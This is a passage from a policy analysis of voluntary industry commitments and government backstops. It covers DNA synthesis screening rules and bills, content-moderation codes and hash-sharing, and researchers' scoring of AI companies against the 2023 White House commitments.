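| IGSC protocol | GenBank or a similar database, and the consortium's own list of regulated pathogens | A human expert |
| Draft US guidance | GenBank, flagging an order only if its closest match is a regulated pathogen or toxin | The company, by checking the customer and the intended use |

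DNA2.0 and GeneArt accepted human review within months of trying to abolish it. Other companies objected before the two companies backed down, so peer pressure could explain the reversal. *Nature* publicised the dispute at about the same time. It quoted Stephen Maurer calling the contest "a race to the bottom", in a passage reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *Keeping genes out of terrorists’ hands*. Maurer was helping to write the IASB code, so he was not a neutral observer.

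Maurer's theory predicts that large buyers would settle a contest like this one. In spring 2010, *Issues in Science and Technology* reported that the drug company AstraZeneca required its DNA suppliers to follow screening guidelines, which gives the theory some support. But the report doesn't establish when that requirement began. Without evidence that buyers complained before September 2009, their role in the companies' retreat is only plausible.

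Officials encouraged the industry without backing a particular proposal. *Gene-makers put forward security standards*, Lok's news report on the November meeting, quotes a State Department official who thought a single code would help persuade other governments and companies to do the same. By then the automated proposal had already been abandoned. A federal advisory board had recommended compulsory screening in 2006, so companies had known for years that a law was possible.

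Many firms already used expert review and sold to large, cautious customers. DNA2.0 and GeneArt probably expected disapproval if they did less, which would explain why both codes included human review. The strongest rival explanation is that the codes recorded what companies were already doing. Lok reports that the IASB code mostly reflected common practice, and both GeneArt and Blue Heron said their own screening differed little from it. An evaluator could separate these explanations by checking whether firms with poor screening improved after signing, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

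The larger firms also avoided the IASB's plan to certify members every year and possibly send them fake orders. Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* (2009), the founders' announcement of the IGSC's protocol, lists five parts, covering sequences, customers, records, refusals and compliance with the law. None provided for outside inspection. In that announcement, members only "reserve the right" to refuse an order and notify the authorities, although Issues in Science and Technology describes both as obligations when the checks leave grounds for suspicion. Most of the members that the MIT researchers tested in 2023 shipped the influenza fragments.

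The founders estimated that they had about 80 percent of the world's capacity to make genes. Later accounts often treat this as their market share, which may have been different. The founders were a small share of the roughly 50 companies making genes at the time.

### Voluntary guidance from 2010 to 2023

American officials rejected their advisory board's call for a requirement and wrote voluntary guidelines. They thought binding rules might impede research, disadvantage American suppliers and quickly become outdated.

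Scientists who discussed the draft in January 2010 worried that it asked for less than either industry code. The government's method could miss dangerous organisms that were not on its lists, such as the SARS virus. One participant warned that if officials endorsed this method, firms that preferred cheap screening would adopt it and the rest would have to follow to stay competitive. The final guidance, issued that October, kept the method. Epstein and colleagues found that the IGSC's 2017 protocol covered more pathogens than the guidance did and was clearer about which customers could buy its members' DNA. The protocol therefore shows no sign of the feared decline, although it is weak evidence of how carefully staff treated orders.

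The history of Responsible Care doesn't show whether companies' experience shaped later law, but individual requirements are easier to trace in DNA screening. For example, the 2010 guidance advised companies to keep records for eight years, as IGSC members had already agreed to do. Officials may have copied the industry, or both may have taken the figure from the law, since eight years was also the time limit for prosecuting misuse of biological agents.

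The change in the minimum length of DNA to screen is better evidence of learning. In 2010 officials wanted companies to detect dangerous sequences as short as 200 base pairs, the units of DNA length. They asked for comments in 2020, and respondents broadly favoured a minimum of 40 to 50, based on their experience with the guidance. The 2023 guidance set the minimum at 50. It also covered RNA and single strands of DNA, because laboratories could now convert one type of genetic material into another (Federal Register, 2023).

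*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that by 2024 large suppliers commonly screened orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently. The guidance gave companies a shared screening method and some legal protection for using it, but it carried no penalties and DNA prices were falling, so mainly the large companies adopted the method. The strongest rival explanation is that they would have screened without the guidance, since the IGSC had adopted its protocol a year before the final version.

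### A funding rule that lapsed

In April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. It required scientists with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that screened orders. Suppliers could declare their own compliance, because the agencies responsible for standards and tests had not yet produced them.

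The rule was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they took 18 months. In June 2026 Epstein and colleagues reported that university researchers were confused about which guidelines still applied.

If companies screen only to satisfy the government, they should have screened less during this gap, but nobody has published comparable measurements of screening before and after May 2025. Even that comparison would be an imperfect test, because companies could still expect a new requirement. The order that withdrew the rule also called for stricter enforcement and a plan to cover privately funded research.

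### Why firms that screened asked for a law

In 2010, an article in Issues in Science and Technology argued that DNA companies had little reason to cheat on screening, because it was cheap compared with their other costs. This became less true as DNA prices fell, since the expert time that screening requires did not get cheaper too. If screening costs an average of $5 an order, that is 1 percent of a $500 order but 10 percent of a $50 one. Commenters on the guidance in 2020 said that screening had become a markedly larger share of the cost of making short pieces of DNA. A firm that skips screening can now undercut its competitors by more than it could in 2009, and a law covering every supplier would remove that advantage.

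Cost cannot be the only reason, because the founders of the 2006 consortium already wanted regulation and hoped to influence it, much as Alcoa did with climate legislation. Companies also gain some legal protection by following official standards.

A less flattering explanation is that regulation could entrench large companies, which can meet its requirements more easily than small ones, as Mehta and Hopkins warn. It is also easy to support a law in general terms. In 2021, when Maryland considered requiring suppliers to be certified, a state technology association opposed the bill, arguing that the matter needed federal regulation. The bill's sponsors withdrew it, and no federal requirement existed at the time.

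Support for a specific bill is more convincing. According to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton, the suppliers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies have endorsed the main Senate bill, which would expose them to audits and fines. They may expect it to hurt smaller competitors more, but companies that were screening mainly to prevent a law wouldn't endorse one.

### The policy of 5 November 2026

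The White House replaced the lapsed rule on 5 November 2026 with NSTM-6, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. It again applies to buyers with federal life-science funding, but suppliers can no longer vouch for themselves. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, describes how it should work:

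1. NIST, the federal standards institute, decides which sequences are dangerous and tests the screening systems.
2. A supplier that wants certification must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of a single strand) through a system that NIST has verified. It must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
3. Federally funded researchers and institutions may buy only from certified suppliers. NIST will send test orders to suppliers as well as testing their software.
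4. A recipient that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in a customer's laboratory. New machines must run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised.

NIH could impose its 1976 guidelines directly on the scientists doing the risky work because it funded them. Most DNA suppliers do not receive grants, so NSTM-6 has to reach them through their customers. It combines pressure from buyers and funders with a government backstop. A university that could lose all its federal research money has a strong reason to check its suppliers, even if none of its scientists is worried about misuse.

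It also leaves much the same gap as the NIH guidelines did. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, as NTI suggests, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. American rules also have limited influence abroad. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, count more than 700 suppliers worldwide and report that only a small fraction have screening that outsiders can identify. Others may screen without publicising it.

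Biosecurity researchers mostly welcomed the policy but identified other weaknesses. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science*, describes several. Kevin Esvelt, who led the 1918 influenza test, pointed out that someone could order many pieces shorter than 50 base pairs from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worried about the benchtop machines already in laboratories, because the policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back but doesn't require it. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work quickly.

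The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, so its outcome is unknown. If funding pressure works, suppliers with many federally funded customers should improve more than suppliers with few. If both groups improve equally, the cause is more likely something they share, such as fear of AI-assisted attacks or the prospect of a wider law. To compare the groups, evaluators would need test results from before the deadline, and the companies would have to either consent to the tests or be unaware of them.

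### The June 2026 letter and the pending bills

Only Congress can close the private gap nationwide. In an open letter published on 3 June 2026, a coalition of scientists, AI executives, security experts and former White House officials asked Congress to pass a law by the end of the session requiring screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, and for the equipment that makes them (GEN, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). Suppliers would also have to keep records, so that investigators could trace an attack even if each of the attacker's orders had looked harmless. The signatories asked states to consider similar requirements in the meantime.

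Chief executives of major AI companies were among the supporters. Their signatures are weak evidence that they would welcome a law on their own products, because DNA suppliers would bear the cost of this law. The law could also reduce pressure on AI companies, since a chatbot's dangerous answer does less harm if the person who receives it cannot buy the DNA.

Two bills are pending. Republican Senator Tom Cotton and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), S. 3741, on 29 January. It was sent to the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write screening rules for every supplier selling to American customers, whoever funds them. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* notes that it includes audits and adversarial tests. PolicyRisk's summary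 of the bill, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists maximum fines of $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations. Suppliers would also have to support a way to detect orders that a buyer has split between companies, which would address part of Esvelt's objection.

The House bill, H.R. 10197, also has sponsors from both parties. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) records that it was introduced on 31 August and referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee. On 12 November NTI urged the sponsors to combine the two bills and aim to pass the combined bill early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Any bill not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A future president could meanwhile revise or withdraw NSTM-6 without asking Congress, as Trump did with the 2024 rule.

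## Case histories from online content moderation

Social media companies have promised to act against child abuse images, terrorist propaganda, hate speech, and false claims about vaccines and elections. People agree about some of these much more than others. DNA companies, by contrast, argued mainly about how to screen orders, because nobody defends selling smallpox genes to strangers. Large social media companies still search for known images of child abuse, but they have dropped many of their promises about false claims. Meta dropped one of these promises in the United States but kept it in Europe, which allows a rough comparison between places with different laws.

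### Matching known images of child abuse

Once somebody has identified an image of child abuse, companies can look for copies of it by comparing fingerprints, also called hashes. These are strings of digits that software calculates from a picture. A simple version works like this:

1. The software shrinks the picture to a grid of 8 by 8 grey squares.
2. It writes a 1 for each square that is lighter than the average and a 0 for each of the others, which gives 64 digits.
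3. It compares these digits with every fingerprint on a list of known abuse images and counts how many differ.
4. If only a few differ, say five or fewer, it reports a match.

Resizing or compressing a picture changes few digits of its hash, so a copy still matches. Allowing more differences catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures. Companies use more elaborate software, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which also tolerates small changes. This kind of matching cannot find an image that nobody has identified before.

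Charities keep the main lists. At the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain, people grade every image and a separate team reviews their decisions. IWF's *All-time hash data* counts 514,831 abuse images and videos that they assessed in 2025. In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) shares fingerprints with companies and runs the CyberTipline, which has taken reports from companies and the public since 1998, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

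American law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material that they know about, but not to search for it. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A*, a summary of the law, the maximum fine for a large company's first deliberate failure to report is $850,000. Many companies search voluntarily, even though a company that never looked would have little to report. According to a Stanford report quoted by the technology blog Techdirt, these searches produce millions of reports a year.

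Congress has an unusual reason to leave searching voluntary. The US Constitution limits warrantless government searches. If a law required companies to search, courts might treat them as agents of the government, and defendants could try to have the evidence thrown out. Companies therefore have little reason to search merely to prevent such a law, though they may fear others, such as one making them liable for what users post.

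A change in European law gives unusually direct evidence of what these searches achieve. In December 2020, EU privacy rules began to cover messaging services, which removed the legal basis for scanning private messages. NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* records that reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58 percent before a temporary exemption allowed scanning again. Companies did not choose when the rules changed, so this evidence avoids much of the bias in comparing firms that volunteer with firms that don't. The figure covers only reports, and nobody knows how much abuse went undetected. The exemption expired on 3 April 2026.

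### Sharing fingerprints of terrorist content

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. Members share digital fingerprints of terrorist content through a common database, and each decides for itself what to do about a match. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2024* reports that the database covers 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts.

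GIFCT also coordinates members' responses when an attack has a significant online element, for example when the attacker streams it. It did so seven times in 2024 and 14 in 2025, according to its *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). Those figures depend partly on how many attacks took place, so they don't show whether the responses improved.

Fingerprint sharing avoids several of the problems that undermine other promises. Matching takes little work once someone else has identified an image, and shared software lets small companies take part without building their own. Companies can free-ride by using a list without adding to it, but this doesn't make the list less useful to others. Child abuse images are also illegal almost everywhere, so companies rarely have to argue about what to remove. A mainstream platform would gain few customers it wanted by refusing to search for them.

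These advantages usually occur together, so it is hard to tell how much each one matters. Apple's experience suggests agreement about the target is not enough. In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photos against a list of known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. Security researchers and privacy groups objected that governments could force Apple to search for other things, and Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022. Opposition to child abuse hadn't weakened, but Apple risked losing far more goodwill by searching customers' own phones than by searching a public website.

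### Lists that outsiders cannot check

Researchers cannot lawfully collect child abuse images to check whether a list of image fingerprints is accurate, or upload them to see whether a platform catches them. They therefore cannot run the kind of test order that exposed DNA companies. Publishing the fingerprints would also help people alter images until they no longer match.

This secrecy matters less for child abuse images, because the legal definition is fairly narrow and trained staff check each one. Terrorist content is harder to classify, because governments disagree about who is a terrorist, and the same video can be propaganda on one account and news or evidence of a crime on another. In 2017, YouTube's own automated systems removed thousands of videos that Syrian groups had collected to document the war. A shared database can spread such a mistake to every member that deletes matches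 automatically. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens from the number of items in the database.

A company saves money by relying on a shared list of content to remove, but it then has less reason to pay its own staff to check the judgments other people made in compiling it. Users whose posts disappear may never learn that the list was responsible.

### How the EU codes became part of the law

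The EU's codes on hate speech and disinformation cover material that is harder to define. *The EU Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online*, from the European Commission, lists the companies that joined the hate-speech code after its four founders, including Instagram and Snapchat in 2018, TikTok in 2020, LinkedIn in 2021 and Twitch in 2022. The disinformation code dates from 2018, and its signatories strengthened it in 2022. Companies could choose which measures to accept, such as working with fact-checkers, labelling political advertisements and giving researchers data.

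Both codes became part of the Digital Services Act (DSA) framework in 2025. The Commission announced this for a revised hate-speech code on 20 January, and it took effect for the disinformation code on 1 July. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* explains that independent auditors check every year whether the largest platforms have kept the commitments they accepted, and that a platform has a month to respond to criticism. Following a code also counts as one way to reduce the risks that the Act requires these platforms to manage.

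Joining remains voluntary, and the European Audiovisual Observatory (2025) notes that any signatory may withdraw from the disinformation code. But a platform that stays out without a good explanation may find it harder to convince the Commission that it is managing its risks. The government backstop is indirect, since breaking a code can be evidence that a platform is breaking the Act but is not an offence in itself.

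### Companies that left or promised less

Twitter left the disinformation code in May 2023, seven months after Elon Musk bought the company and three months before the Act's main duties began to apply to it. The change of owner explains the departure better than the approaching regulation alone, since the other large platforms faced the same law and stayed. Even under Musk, the company, now called X, remained in the hate-speech code.

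The remaining platforms reduced their promises just before the disinformation code became subject to audits. Democracy Reporting International compared the measures they had accepted in 2022 with those they accepted in January 2025. Across 11 services, the average fell by 31 percent, from 77 measures to 53. Adding up its figures for each company's services gives these totals:

| Company | Services | Measures accepted in 2022 | In January 2025 | Change | Fact-checking measures |
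|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Bing Search, LinkedIn, Microsoft Advertising | 223 | 101 | −55% | Dropped all |
| TikTok | TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% | Kept some, if similar platforms do the same |
| Google | Search, YouTube, Google Advertising | 216 | 155 | −28% | Dropped all |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger | 292 | 253 | −13% | Kept nearly all, subject to review |

Measures to support fact-checking fell most, by 64 percent. Google, Microsoft and TikTok dropped all measures on political advertising because they don't allow political ads, although they still need to enforce that ban. Every platform withdrew from a commitment to fund an independent body that would vet researchers who wanted data.

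This kind of count gives a trivial measure the same weight as an important one, and it records promises rather than conduct. Democracy Reporting International also campaigns for stronger rules and has signed the code itself. It cites earlier studies that found only partial compliance, so companies may have dropped some promises they weren't keeping. They may also have dropped some they were keeping. LinkedIn dropped its promises on fact-checking even though its own risk assessment, published a few months earlier, said it used outside fact-checkers.

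Fear of audits fits the details of the cuts better than American politics does, although the Commission published the new lists two days after Donald Trump returned to office and companies may have been responding to that. LinkedIn cited "auditing challenges" and complained that terms such as "media literacy" were too vague. Meta made the smallest cuts, even though it had just announced that it would end fact-checking in the United States. Democracy Reporting International considers the worry about audits weak because the code is more specific than the Act. But an auditor can also more easily tell when a company has broken a specific promise, which may be why companies preferred not to make one.

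One company's promise can depend on whether its rivals keep theirs. TikTok, for example, has said that it may withdraw from fact-checking in Europe if Meta does.

### What the Commission has enforced

The Commission imposed its first fine under the Act on X in December 2025. BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026), an agency report, says the €120 million penalty was for misleading "verified" badges, poor transparency and failing to give researchers public data. The fine was not for leaving up hate speech or false claims. The Commission's wider investigation of X, which began in 2023, was still incomplete in July 2026.

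X appealed in February 2026, but it also renamed the badges and proposed measures to give researchers better access, which the Commission accepted in July. This is some evidence that a government backstop helps, because under the same owner the company had left a voluntary code but changed its conduct after a fine. The evidence is incomplete because X had six months to carry out the measures, and an outside auditor still has to check them.

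To settle a case and avoid a fine, Meta also agreed to let European users report illegal content in two clicks, as Stanciuc reported in *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (2026). Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026) adds that the commitments are legally binding and give users more ways to challenge moderation decisions.

On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from fraudulent advertisements. If it confirms the finding, it can fine Meta up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Other enforcement in 2026 has concentrated on children's safety and addictive design, according to Sarah K's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026), a review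 for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate. A company deciding whether to honour its promises on disinformation has therefore seen fines and investigations mostly over other matters.

Enforcement has also brought the EU into political conflict with the US government. A few weeks after the EU fined X, the US State Department imposed sanctions on five people, including the former commissioner Thierry Breton. Noovo Info's *L'Europe est «prête à défendre» son amende contre X, contestée par Washington* (2026) reports that the US government asked in September 2026 to support X's appeal. The Commission says it will defend the fine in court, but companies may still expect less enforcement if each penalty risks a dispute with the United States.

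### Meta ends fact-checking in the United States

On 7 January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would stop paying outside organisations to fact-check posts in the United States. Since 2016, these fact-checkers had examined widely shared posts, and Meta had shown the ones they found false to fewer people. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* describes other changes announced that day, including looser rules on criticism of immigrants, women and transgender people.

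Meta replaced the fact-checkers with Community Notes, a system copied from X. Volunteers write notes to add context to a post, and a note appears only if contributors who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. This protects against one political side taking over, but it may keep notes from appearing on the claims that divide people most.

After a year and a half, Meta's Community Notes program had 1.4 million contributors and 50,000 published notes, or about one note for every 28 contributors. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, argues that these figures reveal little about whether the system works. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked for notes on posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3 percent of the Instagram posts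 had one, compared with 20.5 percent of the posts on X.

Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts a day as it did under the old programme. Both claims can be true, because the notes may appear on different posts. AFP also belongs to Meta's fact-checking programme in other countries, and the claims it chooses to check are not a neutral sample of false claims. Still, the comparison suggests that notes are not replacing the work the fact-checkers did.

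### The dispute over informal government pressure

American officials urged platforms to do more about false claims, especially during the pandemic. Two states and five social media users sued, arguing that officials had pressured companies into censoring lawful speech. A federal appeals court largely agreed, ruling that officials had coerced or significantly encouraged the platforms.

The Supreme Court reversed this decision in *Murthy v. Missouri* (June 2024) without deciding whether the officials had broken the law. Six of the nine justices held that the plaintiffs had not shown enough of a connection between the officials' conduct and any future restriction of their posts. The majority accepted that officials had influenced some moderation decisions, but found that platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had begun restricting the plaintiffs' posts about the virus before the disputed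 conversations. Facebook had been removing false health claims since 2018.

Like anyone evaluating a voluntary commitment, the judges had to estimate what the platforms would have done without the pressure. Their timeline is good evidence that officials did not start the policies, but weaker evidence about how strictly the companies would later have enforced them.

The Trump administration settled the case in March 2026. The *Consent Decree* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana bars three federal agencies from threatening to punish five platforms to get protected speech removed. The ban lasts ten years and covers only the plaintiffs' own posts. Officials may still give platforms information or say publicly that a post is wrong. The settlement contains no admission that the previous administration acted unlawfully, although the U.S. Justice Department presented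 it as ending a campaign of censorship.

The dispute limits how far the backstop mechanism can apply to lawful speech in the United States. Officials elsewhere can encourage companies to keep a promise by threatening to pass a law, but the Constitution bars American officials from threatening companies for refusing to suppress protected speech.

### What explains the retreat

A change of owner fits Twitter but not Meta, because Zuckerberg controlled Meta both when it started fact-checking and when it stopped.

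Cost is also an unlikely explanation for ending the fact-checking programme. Meta reported spending just over $100 million on fact-checking between 2016 and 2022, while its revenue in 2024 alone was more than $160 billion. Mistakes were a more serious problem than the expense. When Meta announced the changes, it estimated that one or two in every ten of its removals in December 2024 might have been wrong.

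Advertisers' weak leverage over Meta may have made it easier for the company to stop fact-checking, though they do not seem to have asked it to. In July 2020 more than a thousand companies suspended their advertising on Facebook over hate speech, but its revenue grew that quarter because it had millions of other advertisers. As Maurer's theory predicts, a company with many small customers can risk annoying the large ones. Twitter depended more on big brands and lost about half its advertising revenue after Musk took over, but he accepted the loss. In August 2024, X sued several advertisers over an alleged boycott, and an industry group that had set standards for where they advertised closed within days.

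Political pressure explains the timing best. Trump had threatened Zuckerberg with prison during the campaign, and the announcement came less than two weeks before his inauguration. *Meta to End Fact-Checking Program in Shift Ahead of Trump Term* (Isaac and Schleifer, 2025) reports that Meta's executives had moved quickly since the election to repair relations with conservatives. When a reporter asked Trump whether Meta was responding to his threats, he answered, "Probably," though that is only his opinion of Meta's motives.

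Zuckerberg may also have wanted the change before the election. In August 2024, he wrote to Congress that the Biden administration had been wrong to pressure Meta over posts about COVID-19 and that he regretted not resisting more. Platformer's *How Meta's take on Community Notes misses the mark* attributes the change to both fear of Trump and frustration with the error rates. The election may have made it safer for him to do what he already preferred. But if his convictions or the errors had been the only reasons, he could have ended fact-checking everywhere on the same day.

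### The same companies in Europe and the United States

Meta ended fact-checking in the United States but kept nearly all of its fact-checking commitments under the European code, where a law supports them. This is consistent with the idea that companies keep more of their promises when there is a government backstop.

Meta's later choices are also consistent with this. In September 2026 it began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking Latin American countries, while keeping its fact-checking programme there. Geo News' *Oversight Board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) notes that the test came after election victories by politicians who tend to favour looser rules for platforms. Meta left out Brazil, its largest market in the region, where the Supreme Court had blocked X for more than a month in 2024. But Brazilians speak Portuguese, so Meta may have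 wanted to test one language at a time.

Other companies fit the prediction less well. Google and Microsoft were subject to the same European law as Meta and dropped all their fact-checking measures there. The Act allows this because the code includes fact-checking but doesn't require it, as Digital Journal reported in February 2025. A law that lets companies choose other measures gives only weak support to any particular promise.

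The United States is also a poor example of a country without a backstop, because its government was pressing Meta to stop fact-checking. That pressure, rather than European pressure to continue, might entirely explain the difference in Meta's conduct. A better comparison would include a country whose government had no strong view on fact-checking.

Timing could also explain the gap. Meta introduced Community Notes in the United States first and says it is considering a global expansion. *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, an opinion from the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation, warns of risks in repressive countries, crises and some elections. Meta replied in June 2026 with *Community Notes PAO*, in which it agreed to consider the Board's criteria. If Meta ends fact-checking in Europe while the Act is still in force, the apparent effect of the backstop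 will have been mainly a delay.

### When keeping a promise suppresses lawful speech

Some people think these commitments did harm because companies kept them. In the best-known example, from October 2020, several platforms restricted a newspaper story about a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, they believed the story came from a Russian hacking operation. They had no good evidence of this, and other newspapers later authenticated some of the emails from the laptop. Voters had less access to a lawful report three weeks before a presidential election because companies were trying to honour their promises about foreign interference.

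Facebook made a similar mistake about the pandemic. From February to May 2021 it removed claims that the virus was man-made, then reversed the policy when scientists and officials began to take a laboratory origin more seriously. Fact-checkers object that they never had the power to delete posts and that their labels only added information. But Meta also showed people fewer of the posts that fact-checkers rated false, so a mistaken rating could keep lawful speech from its audience.

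Because platforms sometimes mistakenly remove posts, a high removal rate is not a success by itself, especially when experts disagree or the evidence is changing. Platforms still had reason to act, since false health claims can also harm people, and Meta still removes those likely to contribute to imminent physical harm. Mistakes are usually easier to correct in DNA screening, where a researcher whose legitimate order is delayed can explain the work and receive the DNA later, than in content moderation, where a post about an election may no longer matter by the time a company restores it.

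The European hate-speech tests cannot detect wrongful removal of lawful posts, because campaign groups report only posts they think are illegal. Suppose one platform removes 90 of 100 illegal posts that testers report, and would also remove 40 of 100 lawful posts if testers reported them. Another removes 75 of the illegal posts and would remove 5 of the lawful ones. The first platform would score higher on the tests, although many people would prefer the second. Testers could measure both kinds of error by also reporting some offensive but lawful posts, after lawyers from several political camps had agreed on which posts were illegal and which were lawful.

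## Scores of AI companies' public record against their pledges

Several groups of researchers have turned AI companies' safety promises into checklists and scored the companies' published record against them. They rely on what the companies publish because outsiders cannot test a company's security by trying to steal its models.

### From eight promises to 30 questions

Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The text is three pages long and contains eight promises:

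1. Have people inside and outside the company attack its models to find dangers, which is known as red-teaming.
2. Share information about risks with governments and other companies.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copied them could run the model without the company's safeguards.
4. Reward outsiders who report weaknesses.
5. Mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them.
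6. Publish what each model can and cannot do, and what it is suitable for.
7. Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Help to address society's greatest challenges, such as detecting cancer early.

The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best, so it also applied to developers that trailed the leaders.

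In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. They scored all 16 companies on each indicator, making 480 judgements. A company passed an indicator if they could find a document that the company had published by the end of 2024 showing that it did what the indicator described. They did not use leaks or press reports.

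The promise to protect model weights became three indicators:

| Wording of the promise | What a company had to show | Companies that passed |
|---|---|---|
| "storing and working with the weights in an appropriately secure environment" | Security controls for the weights themselves, beyond good cybersecurity in general | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| "establishing a robust insider threat detection program" | A programme that covers its models or AI services | Anthropic |
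| "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it" | Limits on access to the weights, not just to data or code | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |

Anthropic failed on the third indicator because its policy described tools for managing access but didn't specifically say that those tools restricted access to weights. A stricter or more generous reader could easily have decided some of these cases differently. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76 percent. If each had passed half the cases at random, they would have agreed about half the time. The whole team discussed the other 117 until they agreed, and they blame vague wording for many of the disputes.

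### High and low scores

The companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI had the highest score, 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple had the lowest, 13 percent, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, with 11 companies at zero. Those figures give Palantir a zero. In their full table, Wang and colleagues pass Palantir on all three indicators by default because, to their knowledge, it doesn't develop frontier models. That raises the average to 23 percent and leaves 10 companies at zero.

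Default passes raised scores more on the promise to mark AI-generated content, where companies averaged 92 percent. Many passed because their main models don't produce sound or images. Without that promise, the overall average falls from 53 to 47 percent. Some genuine passes also mean little, such as the one all 16 companies got for publishing their models' capabilities, which they had to do anyway to attract customers.

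### Why members of the Frontier Model Forum scored higher

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six companies had the six highest scores, averaging 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 also did better, averaging 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for those that signed in September. Six of the seven were Forum members, and the other, Inflection, scored only 37 percent, so the early signatories' higher average comes entirely from Forum members.

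Averaging Wang and colleagues' scores separately for members and non-members shows where the gap is widest:

| Promise | Forum members | Other signatories | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for reporting weaknesses | 75% | 10% | 65 |
| Red-teaming | 67% | 17% | 50 |
| Sharing information | 83% | 35% | 48 |
| Protecting model weights | 44% | 10% | 34 |
| Research on risks to society | 75% | 43% | 32 |
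| Public reporting | 81% | 54% | 27 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 50% | 27% | 23 |
| Marking AI-generated content | 100% | 88% | 12 |

Peer influence is one possible explanation for members' higher scores. Members share information about risks, and the Forum publishes technical reports meant partly to help them meet their commitments. The four founders averaged 78 percent and the two later members 67 percent, as we would expect if companies learn from membership over time. Part of the 34-point gap between members and non-members is circular, because the six members each earned two points for sharing information simply by belonging to the Forum. But leaving out those two indicators only reduces the gap to 30 points.

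The founders may also have done better because they already intended to take these measures. They set up a safety association in the same month they signed the commitments, so they were probably paying more attention to safety than the average signatory. To separate prior intent from peer influence, researchers could score what each company had published by June 2023. If members were already 30 points ahead, the Forum could hardly have caused the gap.

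Company size explains less of the difference in scores. Apple came last and Nvidia scored 50 percent, while the much smaller Anthropic scored 80 percent, even though large companies can afford more staff to write safety documents.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the first signatories' businesses better than those of later signatories. The table partly supports this. The gap between the two groups is large for red-teaming, which matters most to companies that build powerful models, and much smaller for projects such as AI education, which any company can fund. The promises fit Scale AI's business poorly. It sells red-teaming to other developers, but it failed on internal red-teaming because it described none for its own products.

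Poor fit cannot fully explain the gap, since Cohere, Nvidia, Inflection and Stability AI all develop models and all scored below every Forum member. Prior intent probably explains much of the remaining difference. Peer influence may also have contributed, but scores for 16 companies at a single date are not enough to measure its effect.

### The frameworks promised at Seoul

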